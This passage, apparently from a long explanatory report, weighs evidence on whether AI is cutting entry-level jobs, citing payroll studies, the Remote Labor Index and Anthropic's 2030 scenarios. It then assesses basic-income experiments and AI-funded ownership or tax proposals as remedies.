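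The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, as those already employed have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. This matches the first stage of the sequence Axios described in 2025, in which employers stop opening new posts before they cut staff. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, while employment has held steady or grown where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks and complements what they learn through practice, which would explain why the youngest workers suffer first.

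Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, but neither seems to explain much of the fall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI. In a separate comparison, their employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. That estimate changes little after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, or after excluding computer occupations or technology firms. Allowing for remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners, reduces it to about 15 points. Lambert and Schindler, using job postings and online professional profiles instead of payrolls, found that remote work accounts for much more of the gap.

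Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, halving the estimate to about 9 points and leaving it only weakly significant. If graduates are struggling because the pandemic damaged their education, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But if they are struggling because AI is especially good at what universities teach, allowing for education removes part of the effect that the economists want to measure.

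The timing raises a further doubt, because the exposed occupations had begun to lose ground before ChatGPT existed. They boomed during the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and have since lost 30. The first 13 points of that fall look like a return to normal, which was complete by November 2022. The end of the boom doesn't explain the other 17 points, which were lost afterwards.

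The most serious weakness is the ADP sample, which has too many large firms and AI-exposed jobs to represent the country. In the ADP records, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points from 2022 to 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it grew by only 2.2 points, and the margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues report this themselves and say they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused.

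Other evidence is similar but weaker. Massenkoff and McCrory found that young workers started jobs in AI-exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a drop that is barely statistically significant. They found no such drop for workers over 25. The young workers who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

Research from abroad is divided too. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar harm to the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, beginning in 2022, in both Britain and the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that AI chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours in Denmark.

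The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points to a broader slowdown in the United States, where summer hiring of teenagers weakened even in work that has little to do with AI. A general slump would explain why many young people can't find work, but not by itself why those in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than others their age. AI therefore probably accounts for part of the American gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

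Even taken at face value, the gap is well short of Amodei's "half". It widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, though Amodei expects the pace to increase.

### What the unemployment rate leaves out

A graduate who would have had one of the unfilled posts counts as unemployed only if she keeps looking for work, and not if she stays at university, gives up the search or takes a job in a café. Comparisons between occupations also leave out unemployed people who have never had a job, because the Current Population Survey classifies the unemployed by their last job.

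Some of the fall in unemployment over the past year reflects a smaller labor force. The share of people aged 16 and over who were working or looking for work fell from 62.5% in November 2025 to 61.8% a year later, and the number of people with jobs fell slightly. If that share had stayed the same and all the additional people had been looking for work without finding it, unemployment would now be about 5.1%. An aging population explains part of the decline in the share, and some of the decline may be a statistical effect of the bureau updating its population estimates every January.

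In June 2026, 720,000 people left the labor force, and about 700,000 of them were aged 25 to 34, as Fortune (2026) noted in August. Fortune treated this as an oddity in the data that might already have reversed in July, so it is weak evidence. It would be alarming if it lasted, because people that age are building their careers.

The official unemployment rate could also be missing only a limited amount of displacement. In November, 5.5 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job. If the bureau counted all of them as unemployed, the rate would be about 7%, and millions of people are in this position even in good years. Only 328,000 had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them, down 120,000 from the month before. Uncounted losses could easily be large enough to matter to new graduates, but not large enough to put unemployment at 10% already. Anthropic's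 June 2026 policy framework recommends watching participation, underemployment and wages alongside the unemployment rate.

### Faster AI and slower employers

The payroll records end in June 2026, and AI has improved considerably since then. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents' practical ability on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. Human reviewers count a result as a success if it is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but that figure is more than a year old.

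The index is a better guide to displacement than an exam score, because the projects are paid work and the standard is what a client would accept. But an agent that succeeded on 40% of the projects could not necessarily replace 40% of freelancers, let alone 40% of junior office staff. It would still fail on most projects, and somebody would have to check its work to find the failures. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a clear end, whereas a junior employee spends part of the week working out what a manager wants, chasing colleagues for information and preparing to do the manager's job later.

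A rough calculation shows why a jump of that size could still matter. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a tenth as long as doing the project from scratch, and that a failed attempt is worthless. At a success rate of 2.5%, a firm that tries the agent first loses time, because it spends 10% of the project time on checking to save an average of 2.5%. At 40%, it saves 30% of the time overall. As models improve, employers could therefore go from having no reason to use an agent to having a good reason, and no one could predict that change from earlier employment figures.

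A firm could respond to the saving by hiring fewer people, taking on more projects or charging less. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, it may need more workers than before, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Firms are also slow to adopt the AI tools already available. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but that Claude's actual use covered only 33%. Legal constraints, incompatible software and the need for human checks slow adoption. Amodei expects slow adoption only to delay the job losses. McCrory notes that some essential tasks may be hard to automate, which could slow displacement even as the models improve.

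### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published a model that connects these questions, in a technical report by Korinek and colleagues and an interactive page, *What will our economic future look like?*. In the model, each job is a bundle of tasks. AI takes over some tasks, makes people more productive at others and leaves the rest unchanged, while new tasks appear. The results depend on how capable AI becomes and how quickly firms adopt it. The economists present three scenarios, which they say are not predictions, and assign them no probabilities.

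In the modest scenario in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), AI has an effect similar to the internet's, and the economy is only about 1.6% larger in January 2030 than it would have been without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, although firms don't use it everywhere. The economy is about 8% larger, and knowledge workers' wages stagnate while other workers gain. Anthropic surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in August, and Bao Yilong's *Anthropic又发文*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that their expectations came closest to this scenario. Their typical answers implied unemployment of around 5%.

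Only the extreme scenario resembles Amodei's warning. In it, AI outperforms people at the great majority of knowledge tasks, probably because AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and firms adopt it quickly. Annual growth reaches 15.4% by 2030. Employment in knowledge work falls by 21.5% from its mid-2026 level, and 17.9% of the people who started out in such work are unemployed. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), which covered the scenarios in The National on 22 September, takes its headline from this one. The headline figure refers to knowledge workers of all ages, while Amodei's figure of half refers only to entry-level jobs, so the two are not directly comparable. Both could be true if the losses fell mainly on beginners.

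Overall unemployment reaches 11.9% in the extreme scenario. That is near the bottom of Amodei's range of 10–20%, even though the scenario assumes AI about as powerful as he expects. One reason is that some people move into work that AI affects less, as when a programmer retrains as an electrician. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and the effect of falling incomes on spending, and unemployment probably wouldn't get near 20% without some of these.

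## Whether cash payments would help

If AI pushed unemployment to 10% or more, millions of people would need an income they could not earn. The remedy most closely associated with the AI industry is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Because paying everyone is expensive, experiments usually test a guaranteed income, which goes to a chosen group, most often people on low incomes.

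### Altman's path from cash to ownership

In January 2016, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, advertised for someone to run a basic income study. He wrote in *Basic Income* (2016) that he was fairly confident the country would eventually adopt some version of the idea as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great wealth. He first wanted to know whether people with enough to live on would "sit around and play video games" or "create new things".

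He also took an early interest in ownership, suggesting in a blog post, *American Equity*, that every adult citizen get a yearly share of the country's GDP. In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) turned this into a plan for an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay, in dollars, 2.5% of the value of their land. He assumed that $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land would double in value within a decade, then lose 15% because of the tax. That leaves $136 trillion, 2.5% of which is $3.4 trillion, or roughly $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults.

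In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute" on the All-In podcast. Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future model such as GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

Then, in an interview with the head of The Atlantic on 30 April 2026, he said he no longer believed in universal basic income "as much as I once did". The newsletter writer Weeks quotes him as saying that a fixed payment could be useful but "does not get at what we're really going to need". He now preferred "collective ownership" of computing power, company shares or something else. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same month OpenAI had proposed a national wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would pay its returns directly to citizens.

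The change was smaller than it sounded, since the payments in his 2021 plan already came partly from shares. But he had stopped presenting a fixed sum of cash as the main answer. By then, the study he had asked for a decade earlier had produced results.

### The OpenResearch experiment

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman backed, organized the study. He raised $60 million for it, including $14 million of his own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, also contributed.

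From November 2020 to October 2023, two other nonprofits paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. A lottery decided who got the larger sum. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in or around Dallas and Chicago or in nearby rural counties. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 before they enrolled, so the larger payment raised them by about 40%. Nobody had to work, look for work or answer the researchers' questions to keep the money. Even so, 97% completed the main survey halfway through and 96% the one near the end. These high rates matter because people who drop out of an experiment often differ from those who stay, a problem that damaged the government's income experiments of 1968 to 1980.

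The September 2025 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the payments reduced labor market participation by 3.9 percentage points, or about one recipient in 26. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Incomes rose in both groups, so recipients did not become poorer, but they gained less from work than they would have without the payments.

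For every dollar of payments, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so by this estimate their households lost about $3,300 in other income and ended up about $8,100 ahead.

The estimated effect on participation nearly doubled in the revision, while the estimates for income and hours changed much less. The July 2024 abstract, which OpenResearch still displays on its page *NBER Working Paper*, gives falls of 2.0 points in participation, about $1,500 in yearly income and 1.3 to 1.4 hours of work a week. Vivalt and colleagues note that employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies appear to show a larger effect on work than the surveys alone, which may partly explain the larger participation estimate.

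On average, the security of cash payments did not lead recipients to find better jobs, study more or start businesses, which supporters often hope it will do. Recipients spent more of their freed time on leisure than on anything else, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but the jobs they found were no better, and the researchers could exclude an average wage gain of more than 60 cents. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were not measurably more likely to start one. The payments had no significant effect on degrees, although younger recipients may have pursued more education.

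Recipients' stress, mental health and general well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. The Asia Business Daily, citing press accounts, reports little evidence that overall health improved. More recipients reported a disability that limited their work, perhaps because they could afford to see a doctor who diagnosed it.

### A disincentive or a choice

Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the payments reduced work moderately and that other productive activities did not appear to make up for the reduction. Critics can read these results as proof that free money discourages work. The reduction gives some support to City Journal's fear that cash payments would produce a class of idle dependents, but it was too small to support that fear strongly, since the great majority of people who would have worked without the payments still worked.

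OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, which uses the 2024 estimates, presents the same results as people gaining more control over their work. Recipients were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to be looking for a job, though they applied for fewer jobs, and those who were looking were more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work. The payments had no significant effect on employment among recipients over 30, while those under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. These age differences are only suggestive, because they are not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

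Individual recipients' stories support both answers to Altman's question about video games. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and said he hadn't been doing much "but playing a game really". Lisa used the money to accept an entry-level job that paid less than she needed, and two years and two promotions later she was earning close to six figures. Her story shows what the money can make possible, but such outcomes were not common enough to improve the average recipient's job.

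The numbers are consistent with both readings. A parent who gives up a few shifts gains time she values, and her household is still better off. But taxpayers funding a national program would have to cover both the payment and the tax she no longer pays. The weakest argument for the payments, at least over three years, is that they would pay for themselves by improving recipients' careers.

Evidence from other American pilots is more favorable on average, but not in the larger trials. The American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank in Washington, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025 in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026). Thirty were randomized trials with published results on employment, and on average the payments raised the share of people employed by 0.8 percentage points. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, the payments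 lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. If the review gave every trial equal weight, the other 26 must have averaged a rise of about 1.4 points.

The large trials deserve more trust because most of the pilots were small and lost many participants. But OpenResearch's experiment is large enough to be one of the four, so the 3.2-point figure does not independently confirm its result. The amount and duration of the payments may also matter. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, about 1,070 people received $400 a month for nine months, and the payments had no significant effect on employment.

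### What the experiment cannot show about AI

The payments lasted three years, and recipients knew when they would end. People who expect to need a job again have a reason to stay in touch with employers, so a permanent income might lead more people to stop working. But a temporary income could also reduce work more than a permanent one would, if people take time off while the money lasts.

The recipients also differed from the people in Amodei's forecast. Only about 20% had a bachelor's degree, and $1,000 a month was large relative to their earnings. The same payment would replace about a sixth of a junior analyst's $70,000 salary. It might pay for food while she looked for work, but it would not cover her rent and student loans in most large cities.

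The biggest difference is that jobs were available. Employment among recipients rose from 58% at enrollment, during the pandemic, to 72% by the end, and from 59% to 74% in the control group. The experiment measured how many people turn down work when they can find it, whereas Amodei worries about people who can't find any. If AI could do almost everything, a small fall in people's willingness to work would do little harm to the economy, and the main objection to cash would be much weaker. The objection would still be serious in a milder disruption, in which displaced office workers would need to move into jobs that still exist.

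An experiment with 1,000 recipients also can't show what would happen if a whole country got the money. Landlords might raise rents, employers might have to offer more for unpleasant jobs, and taxpayers would have to fund the payments.

One project does target workers affected by AI. In March 2026, two nonprofits launched an "AI Dividend" that pays between 25 and 50 of them $1,000 a month for a year. The payments may help them, but the project is far too small to measure an effect on employment, because a change of 3.9 percentage points in a group of 50 would be about two people.

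### Amodei's remedies and their cost

Amodei's first proposal was the 3% token tax. By June 2026 he had a longer list of proposals, most of them meant to keep people in work. He recommended wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He accepted that such measures would be costly and inefficient, but thought they would provide more time to respond. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he expected a significant part of the workforce to need long-term support, possibly a basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains.

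Anthropic arranged similar ideas by the unemployment rate at which they would apply. At about 5%, it proposed giving more Americans investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. It also proposed wage insurance, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles. According to its own review of the evidence, wage insurance appears to have raised employment in the United States, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

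At about 10% unemployment, Anthropic's priority would be longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically. This insurance normally requires a work history, so a graduate who has never had a job receives nothing. Anthropic therefore adds monthly payments for new entrants to the workforce who have searched for some time without finding a job, the people most directly affected if Amodei's forecast comes true. It would also support rules that slow displacement if they applied to every firm, which Amodei had not called for in 2025.

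Anthropic lists basic income, public wealth funds and partial ownership by workers as possible responses to unemployment above all historical peaks, but says it isn't ready to recommend any of them. The company also committed $350 million of its own money. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) reports that $200 million will fund policy research and $150 million will fund a fellowship program for people early in their careers. The fellowships will help some young people, but neither sum will compensate people who lose their jobs.

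A national program that paid about 270 million American adults $12,000 a year, the amount in the OpenResearch experiment, would cost around $3.2 trillion a year. That is about a tenth of the country's annual output and more than half of federal revenue.

A 3% token tax could not come close to covering this $3.2 trillion. Raising even $1 trillion would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, roughly the size of the whole US economy, and raising the full amount would take about $108 trillion, close to the output of the whole world. Even the $3 trillion in yearly revenue that Amodei has imagined would yield only $90 billion, or $333 for each adult. If that money went only to people without work, it could pay $12,000 a year to 7.5 million of them. That is slightly more than the number of unemployed Americans today, but less than a quarter of the 34 million there would be at 20% unemployment.

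The real burden would be less than $3.2 trillion, because well-off households would pay back in tax what they received. If AI made the economy grow 10% a year for five years, it would be about 60% larger, and the same payments would take up about 6% of output instead of 10%. Altman's 2021 plan would have raised $3.4 trillion by taxing all large companies and land, not just sales of AI. A basic income on this scale could therefore be funded in theory, but only with taxes much broader than the one Amodei first suggested.

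### Income without leverage

A basic income, if a government could fund it, would replace people's wages but not the political leverage that Amodei fears they would lose along with their work, because they would have no labor to withhold. People could still vote to protect their payments, but they would depend on a government that needed them less and less.

Cash gives people some bargaining power while jobs exist, because they can afford to refuse a bad one. Recipients in the OpenResearch experiment were choosier about jobs, but they did not end up with better pay or conditions. Refusing a job pressures an employer only if the employer can't easily automate the work.

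Ownership has an advantage over a fixed payment because the income grows with the profits from AI. It would also fall with them, so people would carry the risk of a crash. How much they received would depend on the size of the stake. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks to give the US government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). If those companies were together worth $30 trillion, the valuation Amodei has imagined, and the fund holding the stakes paid out 4% of its value a year, each adult would get about $220 a year.

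A bill in Congress, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would take a 50% stake in AI companies, which would pay about $2,200 on the same assumptions. The bill would also give the federal government voting rights and seats on company boards, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The companies could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders says his bill for such a fund would let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans.

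This would be real leverage, but the government would hold it, with a seven-member commission running the fund, and citizens would still have to control the government. Amodei argues that AI may become too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and a state that owned half the industry would have much of the power of both.

A government that gets part of its revenue from AI profits also has a reason to protect them, even when regulation or a slower rollout would be better for workers. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls these incentives "perverse" and argues that the stake is too small to cover the damage if AI is as disruptive as its makers say. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

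Individual ownership would keep the government from holding all the shares. Anthropic's investment accounts would belong to individuals, so a later government would find it harder to take them away than to cut a benefit. But the company admits that the accounts grow slowly, so they would be worth little to someone displaced in the next few years. Small shareholders also rarely influence a company, especially when its founders hold shares with extra votes. Giving people computing power would make them even less independent, because its value would depend on the company that runs the machines. Weeks warns that such schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and argues for public legislation and progressive taxes instead.

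Altman's plans would give people a share of ownership but little control. His 2021 essay proposed a constitutional amendment to limit the tax that would pay for the fund, so that people could not keep "voting themselves more money". That may be a sensible way to protect economic growth, but it would limit what people could vote for just as voting became most people's main source of leverage. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). A 5% stake would give people a share of the profits, but the holders of the other 95% could outvote them.
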